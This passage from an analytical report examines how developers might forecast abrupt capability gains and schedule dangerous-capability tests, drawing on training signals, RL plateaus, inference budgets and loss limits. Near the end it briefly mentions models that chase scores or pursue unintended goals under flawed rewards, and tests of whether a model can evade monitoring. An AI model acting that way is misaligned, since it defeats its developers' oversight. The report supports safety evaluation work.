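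This shows that a general measure can detect real changes that nobody specified in advance. It is much weaker as a warning, because testers can recognise a plateau in the curve only after it ends, and they still have to find out what changed. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to show up, so the measure might miss a narrow dangerous skill. Other studies suggest that the coefficient changes as an ability develops rather than beforehand. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) found that it tracked the start of generalisation in grokking, and *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* found no distinct change in it before small models learned arithmetic and similar tasks.

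The latter paper favours another measure, RankMe, which estimates how many independent dimensions a network uses to represent examples of a task. RankMe fell sharply early in training and then recovered, and on hard tasks this always happened before the model learned the task. In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, it happened about 49,000 steps before the model began to succeed at logical deduction. But the 410-million-parameter model went through almost the same fall and recovery and never properly learned the task. If this pattern appears early in every run, it will precede any ability that develops later, but it will also appear in runs where the ability never develops.

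### Forecasting a single run

Howe tested whether an internal signal could give a usable forecast of a model's ability to copy a repeated sequence. The signal was the previous-token head, on which copying depends. The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in seed, trained on an artificial language with repeated passages. Howe set off an alarm when a head's previous-token score reached 0.10, and counted copying as present when the model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats in two tests in a row.

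The alarm came a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The alarms came in almost exactly the order in which the models learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Howe compared this with a rule based on training loss, choosing its threshold in hindsight to make it as good as possible. The loss rule had the same correlation, but it detected the change as it happened, with a median lead of only 50 steps and an alarm 25 steps late in the worst case.

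Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast window from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. Copying appeared within that window in all 15 remaining runs. Howe then published the rule and, without changing it, applied it to new runs with untested settings. One trial used wider models and a language with less repetition, and another used a different language.

The fixed delay did not hold when the training settings changed. Halving either the learning rate or the number of examples per training step made the gap between the alarm and copying about 2.3 times longer. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came after a fairly constant fraction of the training steps needed for copying to appear, with a median of 84%. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, predicting that copying would appear between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and tested this on models trained with a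 new learning rate.

| Trial on new settings | Rule | Runs in which copying appeared within the window |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | fixed delay | 10 of 10 |
| Different language | fixed delay | 9 of 10 |
| New learning rate | ratio | 5 of 5 |

These tests are unusually strict for this field, but copying is a simple ability and the models were small enough for Howe to train on a single graphics card.

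### Lead time and false alarms

Lead time has to be judged together with the false alarm rate, because a rule can get the longest possible lead by sounding the alarm at the first training step, or avoid every false alarm by waiting until the ability is obvious. To measure false alarms, Howe needed runs in which copying could not develop. In ten of them, the language had no repeated passages, so copying would not have helped. In the other five, the model had only one layer, too few for an induction head. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs.

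Those runs were too easy a test, however, because a previous-token head was useless in that language without repeated passages, so none formed. Howe then built a language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats. In ten runs where copying was blocked, the head formed anyway, and the alarm went off in all ten. Although copying required the head, the head's presence in this language did not show that copying would follow.

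To solve this, Howe specified a combined alarm before the experiment. It went off only if the previous-token head had formed and the model showed a small copying advantage at the same checkpoint. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs, and in ten runs where copying developed, it went off a median of 1,900 steps beforehand. Neither part worked alone, and the small copying advantage by itself gave brief false alarms in two of those ten runs.

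Howe's earlier experiments on grokking show that lead time can be misleading. One probe appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it gave false alarms on new runs and was responding mostly to changes Howe had made to the training process. Another forecaster combined several signals and gave 10,400 steps of warning with few false alarms under normal conditions. It failed when the training method changed, because the features it used to avoid false alarms no longer indicated the same thing.

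*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) found the opposite problem, an alarm that was accurate but late. It used internal signals to predict when a model would get stuck in a loop while writing text. For Mistral, one of the three models, the alarm detected 99% of the failures. That rate alone would overstate the alarm's value as a warning, because more than half of the time it did not sound before the loop started.

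Even Howe's combined signal has an uncertain false-alarm rate. It raised no alarms in the 33 blocked runs across all the experiments, but the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. If a developer watched for 100 abilities, two of which were about to appear, a 9% rate would produce about nine false alarms alongside the two real ones. That might be acceptable if an alarm only led to an extra test, but not if it stopped a training run.

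### What is missing for frontier models

Howe could build the alarm because researchers already knew how copying works and which part of the mechanism forms first. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model writes exploits or plans a cyberattack, and Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. A general measure such as the local learning coefficient does not require this knowledge, but so far it has not given advance warning of a specific ability.

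Frontier developers also lack runs in which the ability can't develop, so they can't measure false alarms. Howe suggests creating them by removing the training data that an ability depends on, or by changing the network's design so that it can't form the necessary mechanism. A developer could do this with small models, for example by leaving out material on software vulnerabilities. But it would have to make sure that the ability was blocked and that the small models gave the same signals as the large one. It would also need several runs with different seeds to set the forecast window, and new runs whenever it changed its training method enough to alter the pace of learning.

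The developer would also have to inspect the network often enough. In Howe's experiments, copying typically appeared when compute had grown by 19% after the alarm. Someone who inspected the network only at each doubling of compute would have about a one-in-four chance of doing so between the alarm and the appearance of copying. Howe also examined larger models, using public checkpoints from two generations of OLMo. In both, the previous-token head was present at a checkpoint where copying was still weak or absent. In OLMo-2, however, that checkpoint was at 1 billion tokens and the next was at 21 billion, so the length of the warning is unknown.

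Even a correct alarm might leave little time. If the same ratio held for a dangerous ability, which nobody has shown, the alarm would sound on about day 51 of a training run for an ability that appeared on day 60. Anthropic used to allow about a month for a full assessment. The alarm would give a month's warning only if the ability appeared on about day 190 or later, so in most runs the developer would have to pause training when the alarm sounded or rely on safeguards already in place.

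## What if ability grows while training scale stays fixed?

A developer could test every checkpoint of a pretraining run and still miss an ability that the model gains afterwards through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, tools or longer reasoning. These steps can add little to total training compute. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes another 10, a rule that requires a test at every fourfold increase will not require another test until the total reaches 400. A test requirement tied to pretraining loss would have the same gap.

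DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows how much a model can improve within that gap. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, according to a 2025 article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They estimate that this stage used a fifth as much compute as pretraining, while *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* puts the figure at 3.75%. Adding either amount to the pretraining compute falls far short of a fourfold increase.

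A new model can even use less training compute than an older one. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A rule requiring capability tests at some multiple of GPT-4.5's training compute would not have applied to GPT-5.

### Converting a gain into training compute

To compare these gains with growth in training, researchers ask how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with compute C, add the new technique and measure the score. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the same score:

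compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Their examples are now history, but one shows the calculation clearly. Toolformer was a small language model that its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Pretraining had taken about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and fine-tuning added roughly 0.1%. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time, Toolformer outperformed GPT-3, which had used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The gain was therefore at least

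3.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 21

The gain was at least 7 on another set of question-answering tests, and there was none on translation. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance on at least one benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people besides the developer can improve a model. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer to allow for such improvements.

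A newer estimate covers reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models. From that curve, it estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1, its likely successor, on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was about tenfold, with a range of 1 to 100. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on.

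For Anthropic's models, about half of the gain came from the extra training and half from longer reasoning during use. Because the two effects multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean roughly threefold from each. Epoch AI calls all these figures highly uncertain because it had few data points and had to guess which model each reasoning model was built from.

Even so, a ninefold gain is larger than any of the testing intervals that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind first chose. A developer that used compute-equivalent gains, instead of counting months as Anthropic did, could treat a new technique as growth and run the next test sooner. But it can calculate the gain only after measuring the improved model, so it still has to test each new technique at least once. An average gain may also be a poor guide to one dangerous skill, as Toolformer's gains, which range from nothing to more than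 twentyfold, suggest. And if no unaided model can do a task, which is when testers would most need a warning, there is no C′ to estimate.

### Larger budgets, higher scores

Testers normally stop each attempt after a set number of tokens, and in 2026 AISI studied what happens when they raise that limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran short of space, and they could submit more than one answer. The last column of the table gives the average gain in points between the usual budget and the study's limit:

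| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

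Models varied widely around the two largest averages, and the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks look small because their usual budgets are already large. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software scores by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. HealthBench scores barely changed when the budget increased 600-fold. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

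Cybersecurity scores kept rising at much larger token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on a suite of 71 such tasks and found that all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

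AISI also expressed these results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A gate that used the smaller budget would have understated the horizon by a factor of seven.

The smaller budget would also have hidden part of the change from one gate to the next, because newer models made better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Developers who keep the budget fixed to compare models fairly may therefore underestimate how fast models are improving.

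Extra tokens improve performance across a whole set of tasks gradually, because each increase lets the model complete a few more of them. On a single long task, however, success can appear suddenly. No model completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack until it had at least 30 million tokens. A tester who raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million could see the same model go from never completing the attack to completing it regularly.

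Results also depend on how testers divide a token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts raised the share of questions with at least one right answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, splitting made little difference, and some of the newest models did better with one long attempt. Repeated answers on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they weren't. Testers should therefore consider whether a real user could check the model's answers.

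More compute at test time does not always help. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on a mix of agent tasks and found that performance leveled off as runs got longer. Separate attempts had limited value because the models could not reliably pick out their own correct answers. McFadyen and colleagues, by contrast, gave credit if any of a model's answers was right. That scoring is better suited to testing what a model could do than what it usually does.

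Larger token budgets can be cheap for short tasks. In the March study, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. A developer could afford to plot a full curve of scores against budget at every gate and see whether scores were still rising at the largest budget.

### Long plateaus in reinforcement learning

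In the kind of reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, training has no correct answer to reinforce.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied what happens near that point. They used puzzles based on Manufactoria, an online game about building factories that sort robots, and invented a programming language for the solutions so that no model could have seen the solutions before. Their starting model had 4 billion parameters and solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, but this stopped helping after about 100 steps, when complete solutions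 were still extremely rare. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

Training the model to write simulations of bouncing balls produced a similar jump. Success on the training problems stayed near zero for a long time, then rose to about 70% around step 200.

A simple calculation shows why such plateaus can end abruptly. Let p be the chance that the model tries a strategy that works. In the most basic form of reinforcement learning, the log-odds of that strategy grow in proportion to p(1 − p), so

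dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

If p starts at 1 in 100, it takes about 95 units of time to reach 10% and another 27 to reach 90%. If it starts at 1 in 1,000, it takes about 1,000 units to reach 10% but still only another 27 to reach 90%, so nearly the whole rise happens while the number of training steps grows by 3%. Many real methods amplify rare successes, which shortens the wait before the rise.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for models that learn tasks of increasing length. When the next length is much harder than the last, the score on the longer task stays near zero for a long time and then rises rapidly. During this period, practice on the shorter tasks keeps improving the model's internal features even after scores on those tasks stop rising, so a tester who watched only the scores would see no progress on either.

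Averages over many problems are much smoother. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes a run of 100,000 GPU-hours in which the average score on 1,000 mathematics problems closely followed a curve fitted to the first half, a forecast over one doubling of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found forecasts reliable up to a doubling in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. Sun and colleagues warn that an average over a mixed set of problems can hide the few very hard ones, where they saw the jumps.

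The large early gains from reinforcement learning may be hard to repeat. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's models to compare increases in reinforcement learning with increases in test-time compute. Matching the gain from 100 times more test-time compute typically took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord attributes the recent gains to developers having started with very little reinforcement learning, and expects most later gains of this kind to need longer reasoning.

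### Does the base model already have the ability?

Other researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities the base model (the model before post-training) already had. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

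Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. For 24 of the 25 hardest problems the model had solved, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs, can add abilities that the base model lacks.

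*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the early improvement on the benchmark came from learning the required answer format, but another 2,000 steps of training modestly improved the model's reasoning.

These findings are compatible with the sudden gains. Yue and colleagues studied standard training on public benchmarks, whereas Sun and colleagues chose problems that the base model never solved and added partial credit to get training started. The results likely differ because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains, standard training gets no signal from a problem when every attempt fails, so it needs outside help to go beyond what the base model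 can do.

If training only sharpens existing abilities, testers can look for them early by giving the base model hundreds of attempts at each task and treating any success as something that post-training might make reliable. An ability that works on average once in 50 attempts would show up at least once in 128 attempts about 92% of the time. Testers would still struggle to tell which rare successes will become reliable. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared 18 post-training runs on two base models. For problems that the base models rarely solved, signals such as the base model's success rate accounted for less than half of the predictable differences in improvement. Existing post-trained versions of the same base model were a better guide.

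If training can create an ability, a clean result on the base model is much less reassuring. In the Manufactoria experiment, the base model failed all 12,800 attempts, yet its trained version later solved nearly every problem. The base model's true success rate may have been 1 in 100,000 rather than zero, which matters for the theory but not for deciding whether a model passes a capability test, since testers would have recorded a zero either way.

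Partial scores don't reliably predict whether a model will learn to solve a task completely. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the model earned slightly more partial credit during training but never produced a complete solution. Developers should therefore test checkpoints during reinforcement learning as well as before it, and space those tests by the compute used in that stage rather than by total training compute.

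Tests of base models can still help compare them. In experiments with small models on puzzles, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with stronger pretraining stayed ahead of others of the same size after fine-tuning.

### Training compute as a first filter

Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argue that training compute has become a weaker guide to ability. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, and more pretraining fairly reliably produced a better model. Compute used for reasoning training can now add far more ability than the same amount used for pretraining. The researchers estimate that o1's reasoning training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, yet o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o.

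The usual count also omits compute spent outside the model's own training. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, but the count would leave out the compute used to train the teacher. The count also leaves out the models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. No count of training compute can include the tools and software that people connect to a finished model.

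The same writers still think training compute can help show which models deserve closer scrutiny, even if it can't predict what those models will do. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and regulators can compare it across companies. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* offers some support. Base models trained with more compute sometimes scored lower than those trained with less, but the best scores that developers reached after post-training rose much more consistently with pretraining compute.

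*Beyond Training* (2026) also keeps training compute as a first filter, although none of the legal thresholds it surveys counts the compute used to run a model. In its example, an ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if the model can reason at length or try many times. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ lies between these figures. High training compute is therefore a good reason to test a model, but low training compute doesn't show that testing is unnecessary.

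All these tests depend on the developer eventually having a finished model to examine. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models that would keep changing their parameters as people use them. Such a model has no final version, so a test describes only the model at the time of testing. One possible response is to require a new test whenever the model has drifted a set distance from the tested version. In January 2026, the initiative said that frontier models did not yet learn this way at scale.

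## What have sudden gains in frontier models shown about the tests?

Most of the evidence on sudden gains comes from small networks or harmless tasks, but in 2026 two companies reported abrupt gains in their strongest models. In April, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could routinely write exploits that an earlier model almost never produced. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company's models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. He also published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use loss to decide when to slow down.

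### Loss and the mathematics results

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI gives the loss of its base models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. The differences look small, but they are easier to judge as probabilities. If the loss is in nats, a model with loss L gives the right next token a typical probability of e^−L:

| Loss | Probability of the right token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
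|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

For more than a year, OpenAI's staff had evaluated their models partly by posing open problems to them. The groundbreaking results began when they upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Du and colleagues also had difficulty predicting the loss at which their much smaller models would learn to answer exam questions. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and he adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

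The change was sudden in calendar time, but the loss had also fallen a long way. Microsoft measured a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same text and put the model in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. A fall from 0.819 to 0.76 is about three-quarters as large as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Progress of that size could make many problems of similar difficulty solvable at about the same time. Researchers would need results from several models with losses between those two values to tell whether the ability jumped or just climbed quickly.

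OpenAI did have the right test in this case. A set of open problems can't become too easy the way an exam can, because researchers can always add harder ones. But a model gets no credit until it solves a problem that no mathematician has solved, so testers may see little sign that it is getting close. They could cover some of the range below that level with recently solved problems that are missing from the training data.

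No gate depended on the result, since a new theorem is not dangerous in itself. But Pachocki thinks that a similar change is plausible in deep learning research, and that a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027. A sudden gain in deep learning research skill would also speed up later gains.

### Limiting loss before the abilities are known

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then set the next limit. Unlike an ordinary gate, which stops a model after testers find a dangerous ability, this limit would apply before anyone knew what the ability was, so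 it could help with dangers nobody has thought to test for.

Pachocki admits four weaknesses. Companies train and test on different data, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and it misses gains made after pretraining. Nobody knows the floor, which is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would be a sixth of the remaining possible improvement if the floor is 0.4, but three-eighths if it is 0.6. Equal steps between limits could therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

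Even comparisons between one company's models can mislead. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, an unchanged model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96, so real progress could show up as a flat curve. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests that companies may need to report loss per byte of text instead, which would remove this problem. Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI acknowledges it has little held-out data.

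In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version of such a limit, in which developers train no models with lower loss for at least the next few months. They think it would do good, but less than other proposals for slowing development. One concern is that developers could game it. For example, they say someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was.

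### Gains that the loss record misses

In the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little while its models became far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Anthropic's chief science officer made a similar point in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he objected to using it as the basis for a limit. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese news report IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

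| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

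Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. If they reward the wrong things, a model may learn to chase scores or pursue goals that its developers did not intend. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, then improve their models quickly once the limit was lifted.

A threshold based on raw compute can also leave out many models. *Certified Safe*, the licensing proposal discussed earlier, would have required developers to predict benchmark scores only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, and many used far less, so the requirement would not have applied to most of them.

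Loss could still be useful as an additional trigger for testing. Developers already measure it throughout training, and an unexpectedly large fall would be a good reason to test sooner. Kaplan favours combining several measures, including benchmarks run after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the company. He also suggests that developers wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. That delay would give testers time to examine the model before it could speed up work on the next one, time that a test before public release does not provide.

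### Claude Mythos and the missing cyber tests

Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a Firefox experiment, compared with two from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's researchers could tell how quickly exploit-writing had improved only because they had recently run the same experiment on Opus 4.6.

The two models may be far apart in scale. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, treats Mythos as having replaced Opus as Anthropic's largest model family. On the logistic curve used earlier, going from 1% success to 72% multiplies the odds by about 250. The growth in effective compute needed for that depends on the transition width:

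| Transition width | Growth in effective compute from 1% to 72% success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4× |
| 5 | 7.6× |
| 25 | 58× |

Outsiders can't tell which row applies without knowing the effective compute of both models. If the gap in compute was large, the ability may have risen fairly gradually and looked abrupt only because no intermediate-sized model was available to test. AISI's results on its 32-step simulated attack fit a less abrupt rise, because the ability was still partial on this longer task when AISI first measured it in Mythos Preview.

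The results from Opus 4.6 could not have supported a precise forecast. Two successes in 300 runs, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 2.4%, and a score from one model doesn't show how steeply the rate is rising. Still, the two successes showed that the ability was no longer absent, which was reason enough to repeat the experiment on the next model.

Anthropic found the gain in testing before it decided to give only selected partners access to the model. That was early enough to reduce the risk of public misuse, but too late to inform the decision about whether staff should start using the model, because they already were.

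The standard tests would not have revealed the size of the gain, because Cybench had become too easy and no public benchmark for writing exploits was hard enough. Researchers learned more by trying the model on flaws in a real browser. Testing more often with Cybench would have shown when the score reached 100%, but not any progress after that. OpenAI's open problems, by contrast, could measure much stronger abilities but were not very sensitive to weaker ones.

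### When a model outgrows the measuring scale

Testers of general ability had the same problem. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. But METR's uncertainty range ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set.

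That range is very wide compared with the pace of progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's earlier data showed the time horizon doubling about every four months. At that rate, going from 5 to 66 hours would take about 15 months. A model could therefore be several months ahead of or behind the trend without METR being able to tell.

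Mythos Preview then reached the top of METR's scale. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, puts the model's time horizon at roughly 16 hours and repeats METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that the problem comes from counting a task as within a model's reach at a 50% success rate. The same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if testers require 80% or 95%.

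Requiring higher reliability would let METR keep measuring progress with its existing tasks, but it would be the wrong way to decide whether a model is dangerous. Someone attacking a computer network can often try again, so an attack that works half the time is already a serious threat. A developer that required 95% reliability could keep rating the ability below its danger level long after attackers had found it useful.

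METR's time horizons are more reliable as a trend than as exact measurements of individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every model equally leaves the trend's slope unchanged, but it could put a particular model on the wrong side of a danger level.

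METR has responded by adding harder and less tidy tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The new set includes tasks that would take people much longer than the original ones, and some that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Fast progress on tasks that a program can check therefore does not mean equally fast progress on every skill that AI research requires, and a test set with only program-checked tasks would miss the difference.

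### One large gain or a faster trend?

A sudden gain on one task and a faster overall trend call for different changes to a testing schedule. If models suddenly get better at writing exploits while their general ability improves at its old pace, developers need to test exploit-writing more often. If general ability starts to improve faster, models will change more between tests scheduled a fixed number of months apart, so developers need to run all of their tests more often.

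The Epoch Capabilities Index shows that the overall trend can be steady. The best score rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 13 points a year. Seven models set new records in that time, and the largest step between consecutive records was 2.8 points. The uncertainty ranges for individual models are wider than that, so none of these steps stands out as a jump.

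Users can nevertheless experience small general improvements as a threshold. Willison (2026), a software developer, described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 as an inflection point. He thought a slight improvement in the models had suddenly opened up many harder coding problems. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 Pro was only two points above the previous record. Mythos may be a larger example, since a graph by Ramez Naam, which Marcus cites, shows it close to the index's trend.

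A broad index can hide gains like these because it averages over many skills. As the earlier example of 100 narrow transitions showed, the average can rise smoothly while models go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at dozens of tasks. A smooth index therefore doesn't rule out a jump in a dangerous ability. An index is better at detecting a change in the overall pace of progress, though the result can depend on the measure. Epoch AI found that three of the four measures it examined sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, fit a single straight line. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

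By late 2026 there was stronger evidence of a faster trend. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9 times from Anthropic's index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. If so, tests scheduled by raw training compute would not have been run any sooner, even though models were improving about twice as fast.

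METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't examine much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative for its main conclusions about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish the conclusions.

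Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single step up at Mythos with no other change in pace, though he acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for it. After plotting the data in several ways, dprkay suspects a substantial jump with Mythos and a faster trend afterwards, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If so, a developer would need to test particular skills more closely and run general assessments more often.

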